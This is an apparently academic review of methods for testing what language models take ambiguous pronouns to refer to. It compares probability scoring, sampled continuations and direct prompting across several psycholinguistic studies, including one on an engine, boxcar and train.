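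The error is more likely to be in the chef results. For the attach/detach sentences, the significance tests agree in direction with the published averages, and the averages for Aya and Llama resemble Qwen's. For the chef sentences, Qwen's figure for "it" is .576, far above the .336 and .352 attributed to the other two. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and only Qwen's figures are free of this problem.

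One possible reason "it" is more probable after "detached" is that writers who describe separating two things often go on to discuss the part that came off. In one of the human completions, a surgeon removes an artificial joint from a bone and examines it before deciding on a replacement. The writer has just mentioned the joint, so a pronoun is natural. After "attached", the writer may go on to discuss the train, which has not yet been named, and so may prefer "the train" to "it".

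### Scoring the nouns

The noun test gives some support to this explanation. The researchers added "the" after "sent" and compared the probability of the combined object's name with that of whichever part was more probable.

| Model | Verb | More probable part | Combined object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | attached | .076 | .114 |
| Aya | detached | .099 | .054 |
| Llama | attached | .091 | .081 |
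| Llama | detached | .134 | .048 |
| Qwen | attached | .059 | .191 |
| Qwen | detached | .206 | .045 |

In every model, the combined object was more probable after "attached" and the part was more probable after "detached". The change was clearest in Qwen, where the combined object was about four times as probable after "attached". The sentence never names this object, so the model must have some way to infer a train from an engine and a wagon, and the verb affects how strongly it makes that inference.

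The paper's description of this result contradicts its numbers. Dang and colleagues' score is the part's probability minus the combined object's, so a stronger preference for the train gives a lower score. They write that the scores were significantly larger after "attached", but the scores in their table are lower and the test statistics are negative. The error is only in the wording, since the numbers support their conclusion that the models favour the train more after "attached".

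The choice of sentences is a bigger concern. The researchers kept a sentence only if the combined object's name was among the 15 most probable words after "sent the" in the "attached" version. This was a reasonable way to check that the model knew about the object, but they set no such condition for the "detached" version. A sentence that gave "train" an unusually high probability after "attached" was therefore more likely to be kept, and this may account for some of the difference between the verbs. Qwen's difference is probably too large for that to explain, but Llama's (.081 against .048) is less secure.

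Counting only the more probable part also biases the comparison towards the train. Aya gave the combined object a probability of .114 and the more probable part .076, but the other part could have had nearly as much, in which case the two parts together would have more than the combined object. Qwen gave the combined object .191, which is more than the two parts could total as the researchers measured them. Their test may underestimate some of the parts, because the published template scores "wagon" directly after "the", where a text mentioning the goods wagon would have "goods".

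Even if all of these problems were fixed, the noun test would still not show what "it" refers to. A referent that the model usually mentions with a noun instead of a pronoun will score well on the noun test but account for few of the uses of "it".

The invented example of the engine, boxcar and train shows how much the two can differ. The next-mention probability was .40 for the train, .30 for the engine and .10 for the boxcar. Suppose the model uses "it" for half of its references to the engine or the boxcar but only a fifth of its references to the train, and otherwise uses "the" and a noun.

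| | Probability of being named | Probability of being called "it" |
|---|---|---|
| Train | .40 × .8 = .32 | .40 × .2 = .08 |
| Engine or boxcar | .40 × .5 = .20 | .40 × .5 = .20 |
| The train's percentage of the total | 62% | 29% |

The noun test would show that the model favours the train, even though most uses of "it" would refer to one of the parts. The opposite could happen if the model used pronouns more readily for the train. Inferring what the pronoun refers to from the noun result would require knowing the pronoun rate for each object, which the study did not measure.

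For Qwen, we can also estimate how much of the probability the noun test covers. "It" and "them" together have a probability of .368 after "attached", so "the" can have at most .632. Multiplying .632 by .191 suggests that the model continues with the combined object's name at most about 12 per cent of the time. This figure is rough because it treats averages as though they described a single sentence. "It", the pronoun whose meaning is in question, has a probability of 36 per cent.

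### Four questions about "it"

The prompts put "it" back into the sentence and asked directly what "it" referred to. This part of the study tested only Qwen and Aya. The table shows how often their replies mentioned the combined object.

| Prompt | Does the prompt name the train? | After "attached" | After "detached" |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every possible referent | No | 11.3% | Rarely |
| Choose a referent from a list | Yes | Aya 37.3%, Qwen 22% | About 21–23% |
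| Can "it" refer to the train? | Yes | Aya 61.4%, Qwen 59.1% said yes | Nearly as often; Aya about the same |
| Is "it" ambiguous? | No | Aya 13.6%, Qwen 18.2% mentioned it in explaining | 2.3% |

When the researchers asked for a list, Aya consistently gave only one of the parts, while Qwen gave both half the time. In one sample reply, about a cyclist who clips a wheel to a frame and checks "it", the model discusses the wheel and the frame at some length but never the bike.

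The researchers sorted these replies into three groups, according to whether they named one part, both parts, or both parts and the combined object. Their published scheme has no group for replies that name only the train, the answer people favoured in the first experiment by Çokal and colleagues.

The multiple-choice question offered the two parts, the combined object, "any of the above objects" and "none of the above objects". Models sometimes favour an answer because of its letter, so the researchers changed the order of the three objects and averaged the results over three runs. Both models generally preferred the object mentioned first, although Aya chose the combined object almost as often in sentences with "attached". Neither model chose "any of the above objects" more than occasionally.

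One sample reply to this question concerns a sentence in which John puts a card into an envelope and hides "it". The model chose the card, giving the reason that "it" refers to the last object mentioned. That object is the envelope, so the rule does not explain the model's choice.

It isn't clear how much the verb affected these choices. Dang and colleagues give a figure of 22.8 per cent for the combined object after "detached" without saying which model it belongs to, and then give 21.3 per cent for Aya. Whichever figure is right for Aya, its preference for the combined object is clearly stronger after "attached". If the 22.8 per cent is Qwen's, the verb made almost no difference to Qwen.

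This prompt is the closest match to the human list experiment, in which people took "it" to mean the whole or both parts about 73 per cent of the time after joining verbs and 28 per cent after separating verbs. Aya's figures for the whole are about 37 per cent after joining verbs and 21 or 23 per cent after separating verbs, a difference in the same direction but much smaller. The comparison is approximate because the answer options differed: people could choose "engine and goods wagon", where the models could choose "any of the above". People also read a complete text, while the models saw one sentence that broke off after "it".

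Asking whether "it" can refer to the train produced by far the most support for the train, but Aya answered yes about equally often when the engineer had taken the train apart. A model that tends to agree with whatever the question suggests would do the same. Asking about something "it" plainly could not mean, such as the engineer, would have helped to measure that tendency.

Some of the answers after "detached" are more reasonable than they look. When an autoworker removes the suspension from a chassis, Aya's answer is that "it" can refer to the car. The researchers count the car as unavailable here, but they point out that a car without its suspension is still a car. A train without its engine is much less clearly still a train. The "detached" sentences therefore do not all rule out the combined object equally well, which makes them a weaker control for both the questions and the noun test.

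The last prompt asked whether "it" was ambiguous, and both models said yes for every sentence. They said no 97.7 per cent of the time on the unambiguous chef sentences, so they were not simply agreeing with the question. Their explanations were more informative. The prompt did not mention a combined object, but Aya brought one up in its explanations for 6 of the 44 sentences with "attached" (13.6 per cent), and Qwen did so for 8 (18.2 per cent). With "detached", the figure was a single sentence (2.3 per cent).

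These numbers are small, but they are the best evidence from the prompts that the models sometimes treat the train as a possible referent of "it". The model had to name the train without help, as people did in the paraphrase experiment, and it named the train more often after the verb that creates one.

### Do the two tests contradict each other?

Dang and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes contain knowledge of the possible interpretations but have difficulty applying it unless the instructions point to it. In the table, the train comes up in about a tenth of replies when the models have to supply it themselves, roughly a quarter to a third when it is on a list, and about 60 per cent when the question is specifically about it.

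However, the four prompts ask for different things, so different answers are not always inconsistent. Someone can think that "it" is ambiguous and still choose the train when asked which object it refers to, because that question can be answered with a best guess. Dang and colleagues argue that a model that recognises the ambiguity should choose "any of the above" most often. This would be true only if the model gave the three objects equal probability. People don't consider them equally likely, since they overwhelmingly favoured the train or both parts in the list experiment.

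Other pairs of answers do conflict. When the researchers asked Aya for every possible referent, it gave only one part. It then called the same pronoun ambiguous in every sentence and agreed in most of them that the pronoun could refer to the train. Any of these answers might be right by itself, but a list of all possible referents shouldn't leave out one that the model later accepts. We can't tell from the percentages whether Aya missed the train as a referent until a question mentioned it, or agreed without a settled interpretation of the pronoun.

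We also don't know how people would answer the four prompts, because the researchers didn't give them to anyone. They concede that people may also find it hard to judge ambiguity. The evidence suggests that many people would not call the "attached" sentences ambiguous. Both explanations of the 2001 ratings assume that the ambiguity does not trouble readers after "hooked up", and in the list experiment only 7 per cent of the answers about "it" after joining verbs were "not sure". The models' unanimous "yes, ambiguous" may therefore be grammatically defensible but still differ from how people read the sentences.

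The prompts are even harder to compare with the completion test, because both the task and the measurement changed. The researchers did not measure the probability of "Yes" when asking about the train, nor did they let the model continue the text after "sent" to see which pronoun it used.

The prompts may also have contained extra information. The paper says they were all few-shot, meaning they included worked examples, but the templates in its appendix show none. An example whose answer was a combined object would have been a considerable hint.

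With these reservations, the results conflict less than they first seem to. After "attached", Qwen is more likely to name the train, mentions the train more often in its explanations, and gives "it" a slightly larger share of the probability split between "it" and "them". Only the raw pronoun difference goes the other way, mostly because more of the probability goes to words other than pronouns. The study can't show whether "it" refers to the train when Qwen predicts that word.

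The experiment ran both tests on Qwen and Aya using the same 44 pairs, so its data could show more about whether the tests agree. If the noun probabilities and the answers about "it" reflect the same understanding of the situation, the model should choose the train as the referent in the same sentences where it gives "train" a high probability. The paper compares only averages, which can rise together even if entirely different sentences raise each one.

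## Can a completion task be designed to reveal the referent?

The words that follow an ambiguous pronoun often make its referent clear, and a model assigns them probabilities without being asked a question. After "John infuriated Bill", the continuation "He had forgotten to pay the rent again" is about John, and "He slammed the door and left" is probably about Bill. Lam and colleagues argue that prompting the model with a question is "necessary" because the word "he" has a single probability, P(he | context), whichever man it means. They are right about the pronoun's own probability, but researchers can also measure the probability of each continuation.

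If w stands for the words after the pronoun, then

P(w | pronoun, context) = Σ P(referent | pronoun, context) × P(w | referent, pronoun, context)

Researchers want to know the first factor, for example the probability that "he" means John. The second factor is the probability that the text continues with those particular words if "he" does mean John. When the words make sense only for John, the sum has one term, but that term is still the product of two unknowns. A useful design has to estimate, cancel or avoid the second factor.

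### Characters of different gender

One way to avoid this problem is to make each pronoun fit only one character. *Predicting Reference* (Upadhye, Bergen and Kehler, 2020) gave two models sentences such as "John aggravated Mary", where "he" can only mean John and "she" can only mean Mary. The study used each verb with 12 pairs of characters, in both orders, and divided the probability of the subject's pronoun by the combined probability of both pronouns. Some prompts ended with a full stop, and others with "because" or "and as a result".

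| Sentence type | Prompt ends with | Subject's share, GPT-2 | Subject's share, Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| John aggravated Mary | full stop | .59 | .51 |
| John aggravated Mary | because | .63 | .61 |
| John aggravated Mary | and as a result | .31 | .43 |
| John praised Mary | full stop | .66 | .51 |
| John praised Mary | because | .42 | .45 |
| John praised Mary | and as a result | .47 | .50 |

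People expect to hear more about John after "aggravated" and more about Mary after "praised". When the sentence ended with a full stop, neither model showed this difference, and GPT-2 showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. When "because" was added, both models showed the expected difference, but it was smaller than in people. After "aggravated… because", people mention the subject next 85 per cent of the time. Upadhye and colleagues called their results mostly negative.

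Those models are now very old. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* later tested ChatGPT and another chatbot, Vicuna, on "Gary scared Anna because…" and "Gary feared Anna because…", and both did follow the verb's bias. Results in German are less consistent. *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs* (Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, 2025) found more human-like choices of referent only in the largest model trained on German alone. The same group reports in *Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models* that training a model to follow instructions also changes these biases, by an amount that depends on the model's size.

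Upadhye and colleagues treat the subject's share as a next-mention bias, but it also depends on how often the model uses a pronoun for each character. This may make the share more useful for studying interpretation. If we could change Mary to Bill without affecting anything else, the probability that went to "she" would go to "he" meaning Bill, and John's original share would equal the probability that the ambiguous "he" means John.

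For people, though, changing Mary to Bill probably also affects how often they use pronouns. They appear to use far fewer for the second character when both have the same gender: 22 per cent after verbs like "scolded", against 77 per cent in the study with a man and a woman in each story. People mention the scolder next only 26 per cent of the time, so at the mixed-gender study's pronoun rates, about 31 per cent of the pronouns would refer to the scolder. In the same-gender stories, however, 62 per cent of the continuations after "He" were about the scolder. The gap is a rough estimate because the figures come from different experiments, but it is big enough for the mixed-gender test to give the wrong referent. Before relying on this design, a researcher would have to check whether the model's pronoun use changes in the same way.

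Gender stereotypes are another problem. Testing every pair in both orders cancels a general preference for "he", but not a preference that depends on the verb. *Implicit causality in GPT-2* (Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg, 2022) tested 246 verbs with 14 pairs of characters, for a total of 6,888 sentences. GPT-2's pronouns generally followed the human biases, but its choices were at chance when the verb's bias was toward the subject and the subject was female. Zarrieß, Gröner and colleagues (2022) found that the biases in two German models were weak and changed unpredictably with the characters' names and genders.

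Occupations can have a similar effect. *GRUFF* (2026) tests whether models keep using the right German pronoun for a person. It examines cases where a model links a pronoun to a stereotypical occupation even though the article and noun mark a different gender. German models were less biased than English ones overall, apparently because the noun repeats the gender information.

### Words that fit only one referent

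If the characters must have the same gender, or the candidates are an engine, a boxcar and a train, the evidence has to come from the words after the pronoun. In a famous example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they…" can continue with "feared violence", which fits the councilmen, or "advocated violence", which fits the demonstrators. A researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "feared" and "advocated" after "they".

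Unfortunately, "feared" could win just because it is a more common word, or because fear is a more usual reason to mention. One remedy is to estimate the second factor by replacing the pronoun with a name. If "feared" fits only the councilmen, then

P(councilmen | "they", context) ≈ P("feared" | …because they) ÷ P("feared" | …because the councilmen)

Suppose "feared" has a probability of .06 after "they" and .08 after "the councilmen", while "advocated" has .002 after "they" and .01 after "the demonstrators". Dividing each verb's first probability by its second gives corrected estimates of .75 for the councilmen and .20 for the demonstrators. The uncorrected probabilities would make the demonstrators seem much less likely, because "feared" is 30 times as probable as "advocated" after "they". The corrected estimates can't add up to more than 1 if the method's assumptions hold, so their sum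 is also a check on the method.

The main assumption is that a name can stand in for the pronoun. Repeating "the councilmen" where most writers would use "they" may itself change what the model predicts next. The train example would require a noun the text has not introduced, which is a bigger change.

A more common correction adjusts for word frequency alone. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, used it to compare sentences with different wording:

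SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − Σ log P(w)] ÷ |s|

P(s) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sentence, P(w) is how often each word occurs in a large collection of text, and |s| is the number of tokens. The score keeps a sentence from being ranked lower merely because it is long or contains rare words. It does not correct for plausibility, because fear of violence is still a likelier reason to refuse a permit than the demonstrators' opinions, however common the words are.

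It also matters where the scoring starts. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared the probability of a continuation like "It was away on the meadow" after "The farmer owned a cow" and after "The farmer didn't own a cow". Only the first sentence gives "it" a cow to refer to, and all six models gave the continuation a higher probability after that sentence. When the researchers added "in fact" to the start of the continuation, all six gave it a higher probability after the second sentence, while people's preferences did not change.

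Zhu and colleagues suggest that "in fact" tends to occur with double negation, as in "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow", and makes the text less coherent after a plain statement like "The farmer owned a cow". Their score covered the whole continuation, including "in fact" and "it", so a phrase unrelated to the cow could decide the result. Putting "In fact, it" in the context and scoring only the words that follow would remove this effect, and would also remove the pronoun's own probability from the score.

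### A control continuation

Another way to deal with the second factor is to compare the continuation with one that does not depend on the referent. *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity* (Schuster and Linzen, 2022) used this design to test whether models' predictions reflect when a sentence introduces something that later text can refer to. "John owns a dog" introduces a dog, and "John doesn't own a dog" normally does not. "It has a red collar" therefore makes sense only after the first.

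Comparing the probability of the collar sentence in the two contexts would be risky. One context might make some unrelated continuation extremely likely, leaving less probability for everything else. Schuster and Linzen therefore added a control, "It is not a big deal", in which "it" does not refer to an animal and which fits both contexts. Their test is whether

P(R | C₁) ÷ [P(R | C₁) + P(N | C₁)] > P(R | C₂) ÷ [P(R | C₂) + P(N | C₂)]

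where R is the continuation that refers back, N is the control, C₁ is the context that introduces the dog and C₂ is the one that does not.

They wrote 16 base contexts and made four pairs from each, giving 64 items. The pairs contrasted a plain statement with a negated one, a plain statement with "wants to", "know" with "doubt", and "managed to" with "failed to". Four sizes of GPT-2 and the largest GPT-3 model passed almost every item in three of the contrasts but performed at about chance on "know" and "doubt".

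The human results show how hard it is to write a continuation that fits only one context. People often accepted "It is very noisy at night" after "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", apparently because they read the noise as a reason for the doubt, which makes sense even if the rat doesn't exist.

The control can also produce a false success. Suppose the collar sentence has a probability of .002 in both contexts, but "It is not a big deal" rises from .001 after "owns" to .003 after "doesn't own". The collar sentence's share falls from 67 to 40 per cent, and the model passes although negation did not change the probability of the sentence about the dog. Schuster and Linzen recognised that a model might have learned only that negated sentences often precede the kind of "it" in "It is not a big deal".

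Their second experiment did not need the control because it put two nouns in each context, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat". The models chose between "The dog follows him…" and "The cat follows him…". GPT-3 beat chance in all four contrasts, but it chose correctly for all four orders of the nouns and verbs only slightly more than half the time. The smallest GPT-2 chose the same noun for all four orders in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-3. The experiment tests nouns instead of pronouns, but it shows that a model can choose correctly in one sentence because it favours a particular word.

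Later work suggests that the failures were partly due to the distance between the dog's introduction and the continuation. Zhu and Frank (2024), in *LIEDER*, reanalysed the 2022 data and found that the models did better when this distance was shorter. They also tested five Llama models and two newer GPT base models. All seven almost always gave "The dog is very cute" a higher probability after a context with one dog than after a context with none.

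Contexts with two dogs were harder. It is odd to follow "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too" with "The dog", because that could mean either one. People preferred a context in which only the first man owned a dog in 75 per cent of cases, but only the largest Llama 3 model did better than chance. Changing the second "a dog" to "a different dog" helped the models, which suggests that they had not clearly distinguished the two dogs.

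The 2022 result also doesn't describe what models can do now. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-3, outperform people at tracking entities in short, natural stories. The paper points out that a model's output cannot show how it tracked the entities.

All of these tests show at most whether the text has made a referent available. For the engine sentence, a control could help show that the train is available after "attached" but not after "detached". To show that "it" refers to the train, the continuation would have to be true of the train but not of the engine or the boxcar, such as "It was now two vehicles long".

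### Sampling and annotation

Researchers can let the model write many continuations, rather than choosing them in advance, and have people mark what each pronoun refers to. The proportion of continuations in which "it" refers to the train estimates P(train | "it", context) directly. These continuations all count, whatever their wording, so nobody has to estimate how likely a particular sentence is. With 100 samples, the standard error is at most five percentage points. Even a base model can write the continuations. Lam and colleagues had people check continuations of this kind, but they instructed their models to write them.

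The samples have to reflect the model's actual probabilities. Schuster and Linzen sampled sentences from GPT-3 at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely. If the model had two possible next words with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, they would be sampled about 88 and 12 per cent of the time. That is fine for studying typical output but not for measuring how strongly a model prefers one referent.

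A linguistics student who did not know the purpose of the study annotated the samples. In GPT-3's sentences, 52 per cent of the expressions referred back to something the context had introduced and 21 per cent to something it had not. For the largest GPT-2, the figures were 44 and 22 per cent. After a text in which Chris knits a hat but fails to knit a bag, for example, GPT-3 continued, "The bag is not stuffed." The models therefore made this kind of error in their own text too, not only when scoring sentences they would hardly ever write.

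Annotators can't always recover the referent. If a model continues "sent it" with "to Corning", "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train. Liao and colleagues could ask their human writers whom they meant, but asking the model would turn the test into a prompted interpretation.

Annotators may also read more sense into a model's text than it contains. Huynh and colleagues had people rate 1,000 of GPT-2's explanations, and only 32 per cent averaged at least 4 out of 5 for being reasonable. One of the worst was "The woman surprised the man because he was wearing a black suit". The suit would make more sense as a reason if the woman were wearing it, but "he" has to mean the man. If both characters had been men, an annotator would probably have decided that "he" meant the one who caused the surprise, and the mistake would have gone unrecorded. This is less of a worry with newer models,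 which write more coherent explanations.

### Scoring and annotation in one study

Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, used both methods to study gender-inclusive language. Their texts introduced a group with a masculine, feminine or neutral noun, such as "sportsmen", "sportswomen" or "athletes". The next sentence began "It was obvious that some of the…", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "men", "women" and "people". In a singular version, they compared "he", "she" and "they".

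In English, the word that matched the group's gender was usually the most probable. After neutral plural nouns, Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, gave "men" about three times the probability of "women". After neutral singular nouns, it gave "they" 12 per cent of the probability of "he". (The paper describes "he" as 88 per cent more probable, but it was almost nine times as probable.) The German model always favoured "Männer" (men), even after feminine nouns, although gender-inclusive forms such as "Akademiker*innen" raised the probability of the words for women and people.

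In the other half of the study, the models wrote the continuations, and annotators recorded the gender of the people mentioned in them and whether those people could be the ones from the first sentence.

| Language | Continuations | Referred back | Did not refer back | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 630 | 396 (62.9%) | 226 (35.9%) | 8 (1.3%) |
| German | 160 | 100 (62.5%) | 60 (37.5%) | 0 |

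More than a third of the continuations were not about the original group. The true proportion may be higher, because Bartl and colleagues asked their English annotators only whether the continuation could refer back to that group. Three people annotated each English continuation, with substantial but imperfect agreement. One of the researchers annotated all the German ones.

When an English continuation did refer back, its gender nearly always matched the original noun, which makes the scoring results harder to interpret. Bartl and colleagues take the probability of "men" after a feminine noun as evidence of masculine bias. But if the sportswomen are waiting on the steps and some of the men are in a good mood, the men are presumably other people. Their guidelines include a similar example of a continuation that does not refer back, in which daughters wait near a barrier and "most of the men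 had been drinking". The scored probability therefore includes both references to the group and mentions of new people. The annotated set used fewer nouns, mostly family words such as "wives" and "parents", so its proportions can't be used to correct the scores.

When the noun is neutral, "men" could refer to some of the athletes, so the preference for "men" over "women" is better evidence of bias. That preference still includes any cases where "men" refers to men outside the group.

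The German results depended on the method. The scores strongly favoured "men", while the written continuations mostly kept the gender of the original noun. The two differed partly because the model often repeated the original phrase, which was not among the three words the researchers scored. This repetition also limits what the continuations can show about interpretation. Bartl and colleagues conclude that the model was copying the inclusive form, not necessarily interpreting it as neutral.

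Any test that scores a fixed list of words can miss other words for the same referent. "The athletes", "the team" and "people" might all refer to one group, with the probability split among them. The noun test on engines and trains had the same weakness, since it scored only one name for each object.

A model's wording can also change when the referent does not. Bartl and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 further trained on text in which singular "they" replaced "he" and "she". It preferred "they" even after nouns like "sportswoman". A researcher who took that pronoun as evidence about the person's gender would have concluded that the model no longer treated "sportswoman" as referring to a woman.

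## Is asking the model directly a better test?

A model's answer to "What does 'it' refer to?" can name a specific referent, such as the train, which the probability of "it" can't do. But to answer, the model also has to understand the question, apply a concept such as "refer to" or "ambiguous" to the text, and reply in the right format. It can give a wrong answer because it fails at any of these steps. It may also give a right answer only because the question contains a cue or because it tends to say yes.

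A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the question is whether "it" refers to the train. In a proportion c of cases, the reply depends on how the model interprets the pronoun. In the rest it depends on something else, and the model says yes with probability g. If r is the probability that the model takes "it" to mean the train, then

P("yes") = c × r + (1 − c) × g

With c = .5, g = .9 and r = .3, the model outputs "yes" 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as it takes "it" to mean the train.

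Two control questions could correct the figure. In this example, the model would say yes 45 per cent of the time when asked about something "it" can't mean, such as the engineer, and 95 per cent of the time when asked about something "it" must mean. The 60 per cent for the train is 15 points above the lower control, and the two controls are 50 points apart, so r is 15 ÷ 50, or .3. The correction assumes that c and g are the same for all three questions, which may be false for the train because the text never names it. Without controls, though, the 60 per cent is almost impossible to interpret.

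### What Hu and Levy compared

The dispute about prompting and probabilities largely began with Hu and Levy, who tested six models on four tasks. Three of the models were versions of Flan-T5 with 80 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and three were OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

| Task | Example | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings" | 384 factual sentences and 222 news items |
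| Choose the more plausible word | "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | 395 pairs |
| Judge a single sentence | "Every child has studied" or "have studied" | 735 pairs, with one sentence in each prompt |
| Choose the better sentence | The same | The same 735 pairs, with both sentences in the prompt |

For each task, they compared the direct method with three kinds of prompt, ordered from closest to furthest from ordinary prediction. The first puts a question before the text, so the model still predicts "wings" immediately after "four large". The second adds an instruction that begins by telling the model it is a helpful writing assistant. The third puts the question after the text, so the model has to predict "wings" after the word "Answer".

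The direct method nearly always performed best. Its results correlated less with the prompted results as the prompts became less like direct measurement and the tasks less like word prediction. Exceptions to the direct method's advantage included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best with the writing-assistant prompt. In a small follow-up in Chinese, one GPT-3.5 model chose the better sentence about 80 per cent of the time with prompts but only 60 per cent with the direct method. Hu and Levy suggest that the extra Chinese text in the prompt helped a model that OpenAI had optimised for English.

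Some of these comparisons favoured the direct method. The models had been trained to predict the next word, which is what the first task scores. In the third task, the direct method used both sentences of a pair, while each prompt contained only one. Putting both sentences in the prompt raised the accuracy of every model that had been above chance, so part of the gap came from this difference.

Hu and Levy conclude that a model may have a piece of linguistic knowledge even if it fails a prompt that tests for it. This is a narrower claim than their title suggests. They don't argue that researchers should stop using prompts, and they point out that some questions would be hard to test by comparing probabilities.

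What a pronoun refers to is one of those questions. In all four tasks, the right and wrong answers are different words or sentences, so the model gives each its own probability. It can't do this for the possible referents of "it", because the word is the same whichever one is meant. Even the 90 of the 735 pairs that test reflexive pronouns avoid this problem. In "The senator near the clerks hurt herself", where "themselves" would be wrong, grammar allows only one antecedent, so choosing the right word is enough.

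Hu and Levy therefore give us good reason to doubt that a model has misunderstood a pronoun just because it answers a direct question about it wrongly. But their results don't suggest that the probability of "it" is a better measure of what the model takes "it" to refer to.

### Can models report their own probabilities?

If a model could consult its own predictions when answering a question, researchers might be able to prompt it instead of measuring its probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their first experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences, then asked the model which was better using eight different prompts. Some prompts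 asked about grammar, and one asked which sentence the model, "as a large language model", was more likely to produce.

The researchers tried to separate this ability from problems with the answer format. They ended each prompt with "My answer is", so that a number would naturally come next, and averaged the results over both orders of the options.

Both methods were accurate, but they often disagreed about which sentences were difficult. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about .25. If each method picked the grammatical sentence 90 per cent of the time, they would agree on 82 per cent of the pairs even if their errors were unrelated. A kappa of .25 would raise that to only 86.5 per cent. Two tests can therefore both be highly accurate and still fail on different sentences.

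A model's answers might still match its own probabilities better than another model's simply because the two models learned different things. Song and colleagues therefore included near-identical models that differed only in the random order of their training data. If a model has special access to its own predictions, its answers should match its own probabilities better than its twin's.

The models' answers did not correlate more strongly with their own probabilities than with those of other models. In the OLMo family, the average correlation between answers and probabilities over all the sentence pairs was .36, both within a model and between models. For the 294 pairs on which models disagreed most, it was about .13 within a model and .14 between models. A second experiment, on word prediction, gave the same result.

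Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when tested by direct probability, while those with 70 billion or more were more accurate when prompted. The open models Hu and Levy tested had at most 3 billion, so the advantage they found for direct measurement may not apply to today's large models. Larger models may be better at the extra work that a question requires. An earlier study of this extra work, called auxiliary task demands, supports this explanation.

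The lack of introspection matters less for pronouns than it may seem. A question about what "it" refers to is about the sentence, so a reader can answer without knowing anything about their own mental processes. A model may do the same by working out the referent when it reads the question. However, the result does undermine the claim that this answer reports the interpretation the model would have used if it had continued the text instead.

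### The dispute about grammar judgements

A public exchange about grammar shows that the two methods can lead to very different conclusions. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether 80 sentences were grammatically correct. Half were, and each sentence appeared ten times. The models answered correctly 57 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences.

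The main problem was that the models answered yes too often. Davinci3 answered yes 89 per cent of the time and was right 56 per cent of the time, which implies that it answered yes to about 95 per cent of the grammatical sentences and 84 per cent of the ungrammatical ones. In the simple calculation above, that makes c about .11, so only about a ninth of its answers would have depended on the grammar.

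Such a bias can also raise a score. In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, many models leaned towards "yes" or "maybe" on a test where a disproportionate number of the correct answers were "yes". Newer models had a weaker bias and scored lower as a result.

Dentella and colleagues also found that the models gave different answers to the same question. On average, 1.84 of the ten answers to a sentence differed from the model's more common answer. Some of this is random sampling, because a model that gives "Yes" a probability of .8 should say no about twice in ten tries. But sampling does not explain the low accuracy, because the results were much the same when Dentella and colleagues counted only the more common answer to each sentence.

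In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied that the test also depended on whether the models knew what "grammatically correct" means. They paired every sentence with one that differed only in the relevant piece of grammar and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. On this test, the models scored nearly perfectly on every construction except centre embedding, which puts one clause inside another, as in "The trophy that the athlete won was missing". People scored only 47 per cent on those sentences.

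The probabilities also predicted human judgements. The lower a sentence's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) compared with its partner's, the more people accepted it. The correlations were −.74 and −.67 for the two models tested.

In the original study, people pressed one of two keys, while the models could write anything. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* discusses how such differences in task setup can make performance a poor guide to ability. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues gave models the instructions that people had received, which asked for the letter C if the sentence was correct and N if it was not. With these instructions, davinci3 no longer favoured yes, but it still scored near chance. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored people.

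That last result depends on whose grammar counts as correct. Dentella and colleagues marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 per cent of participants accepted sentences of that type. A model can outscore people on such items by agreeing with the researchers when many speakers don't.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the probability test had replaced the original task with an easier one. People had judged each sentence by itself, while the models only had to rank two. They argued that if probability measures grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified only 60 per cent of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58 per cent for davinci3, close to the accuracy of the prompted answers.

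This finding shows that the probability of a single sentence is not a grammar judgement. It is weak evidence that the models had not learned the grammar, because length and rare words also lower a sentence's probability. Researchers compare closely matched sentences to remove most of that problem. *Language Models as Models of Language* reviews the exchange and similarly concludes that the results from matched sentences strongly qualify the original negative finding.

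The objection is stronger for pronouns. The two sentences in a well-made grammatical pair differ in one thing, and grammar determines which is right. Changing "attached" to "detached" can change several things at once, so the pair doesn't isolate the referent the way a grammatical pair isolates an error.

### A case where prompting scored higher

In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) applied Hu and Levy's comparison to inferences that go beyond the literal meaning of a sentence. If someone says a movie is good, we may infer that it isn't excellent, because they would probably have said "excellent" if it were. Linguists call this a scalar implicature. Its strength varies by word. People readily take "some" to imply "not all", but are less likely to take "warm" to imply "not hot".

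The study used 60 pairs of words and 100 sentences for each pair. The direct method checked whether "The movie is not excellent" was more probable than "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". In one prompted version, the model answered whether each of those two sentences could be concluded from "The movie is good". In the other, it chose between the two.

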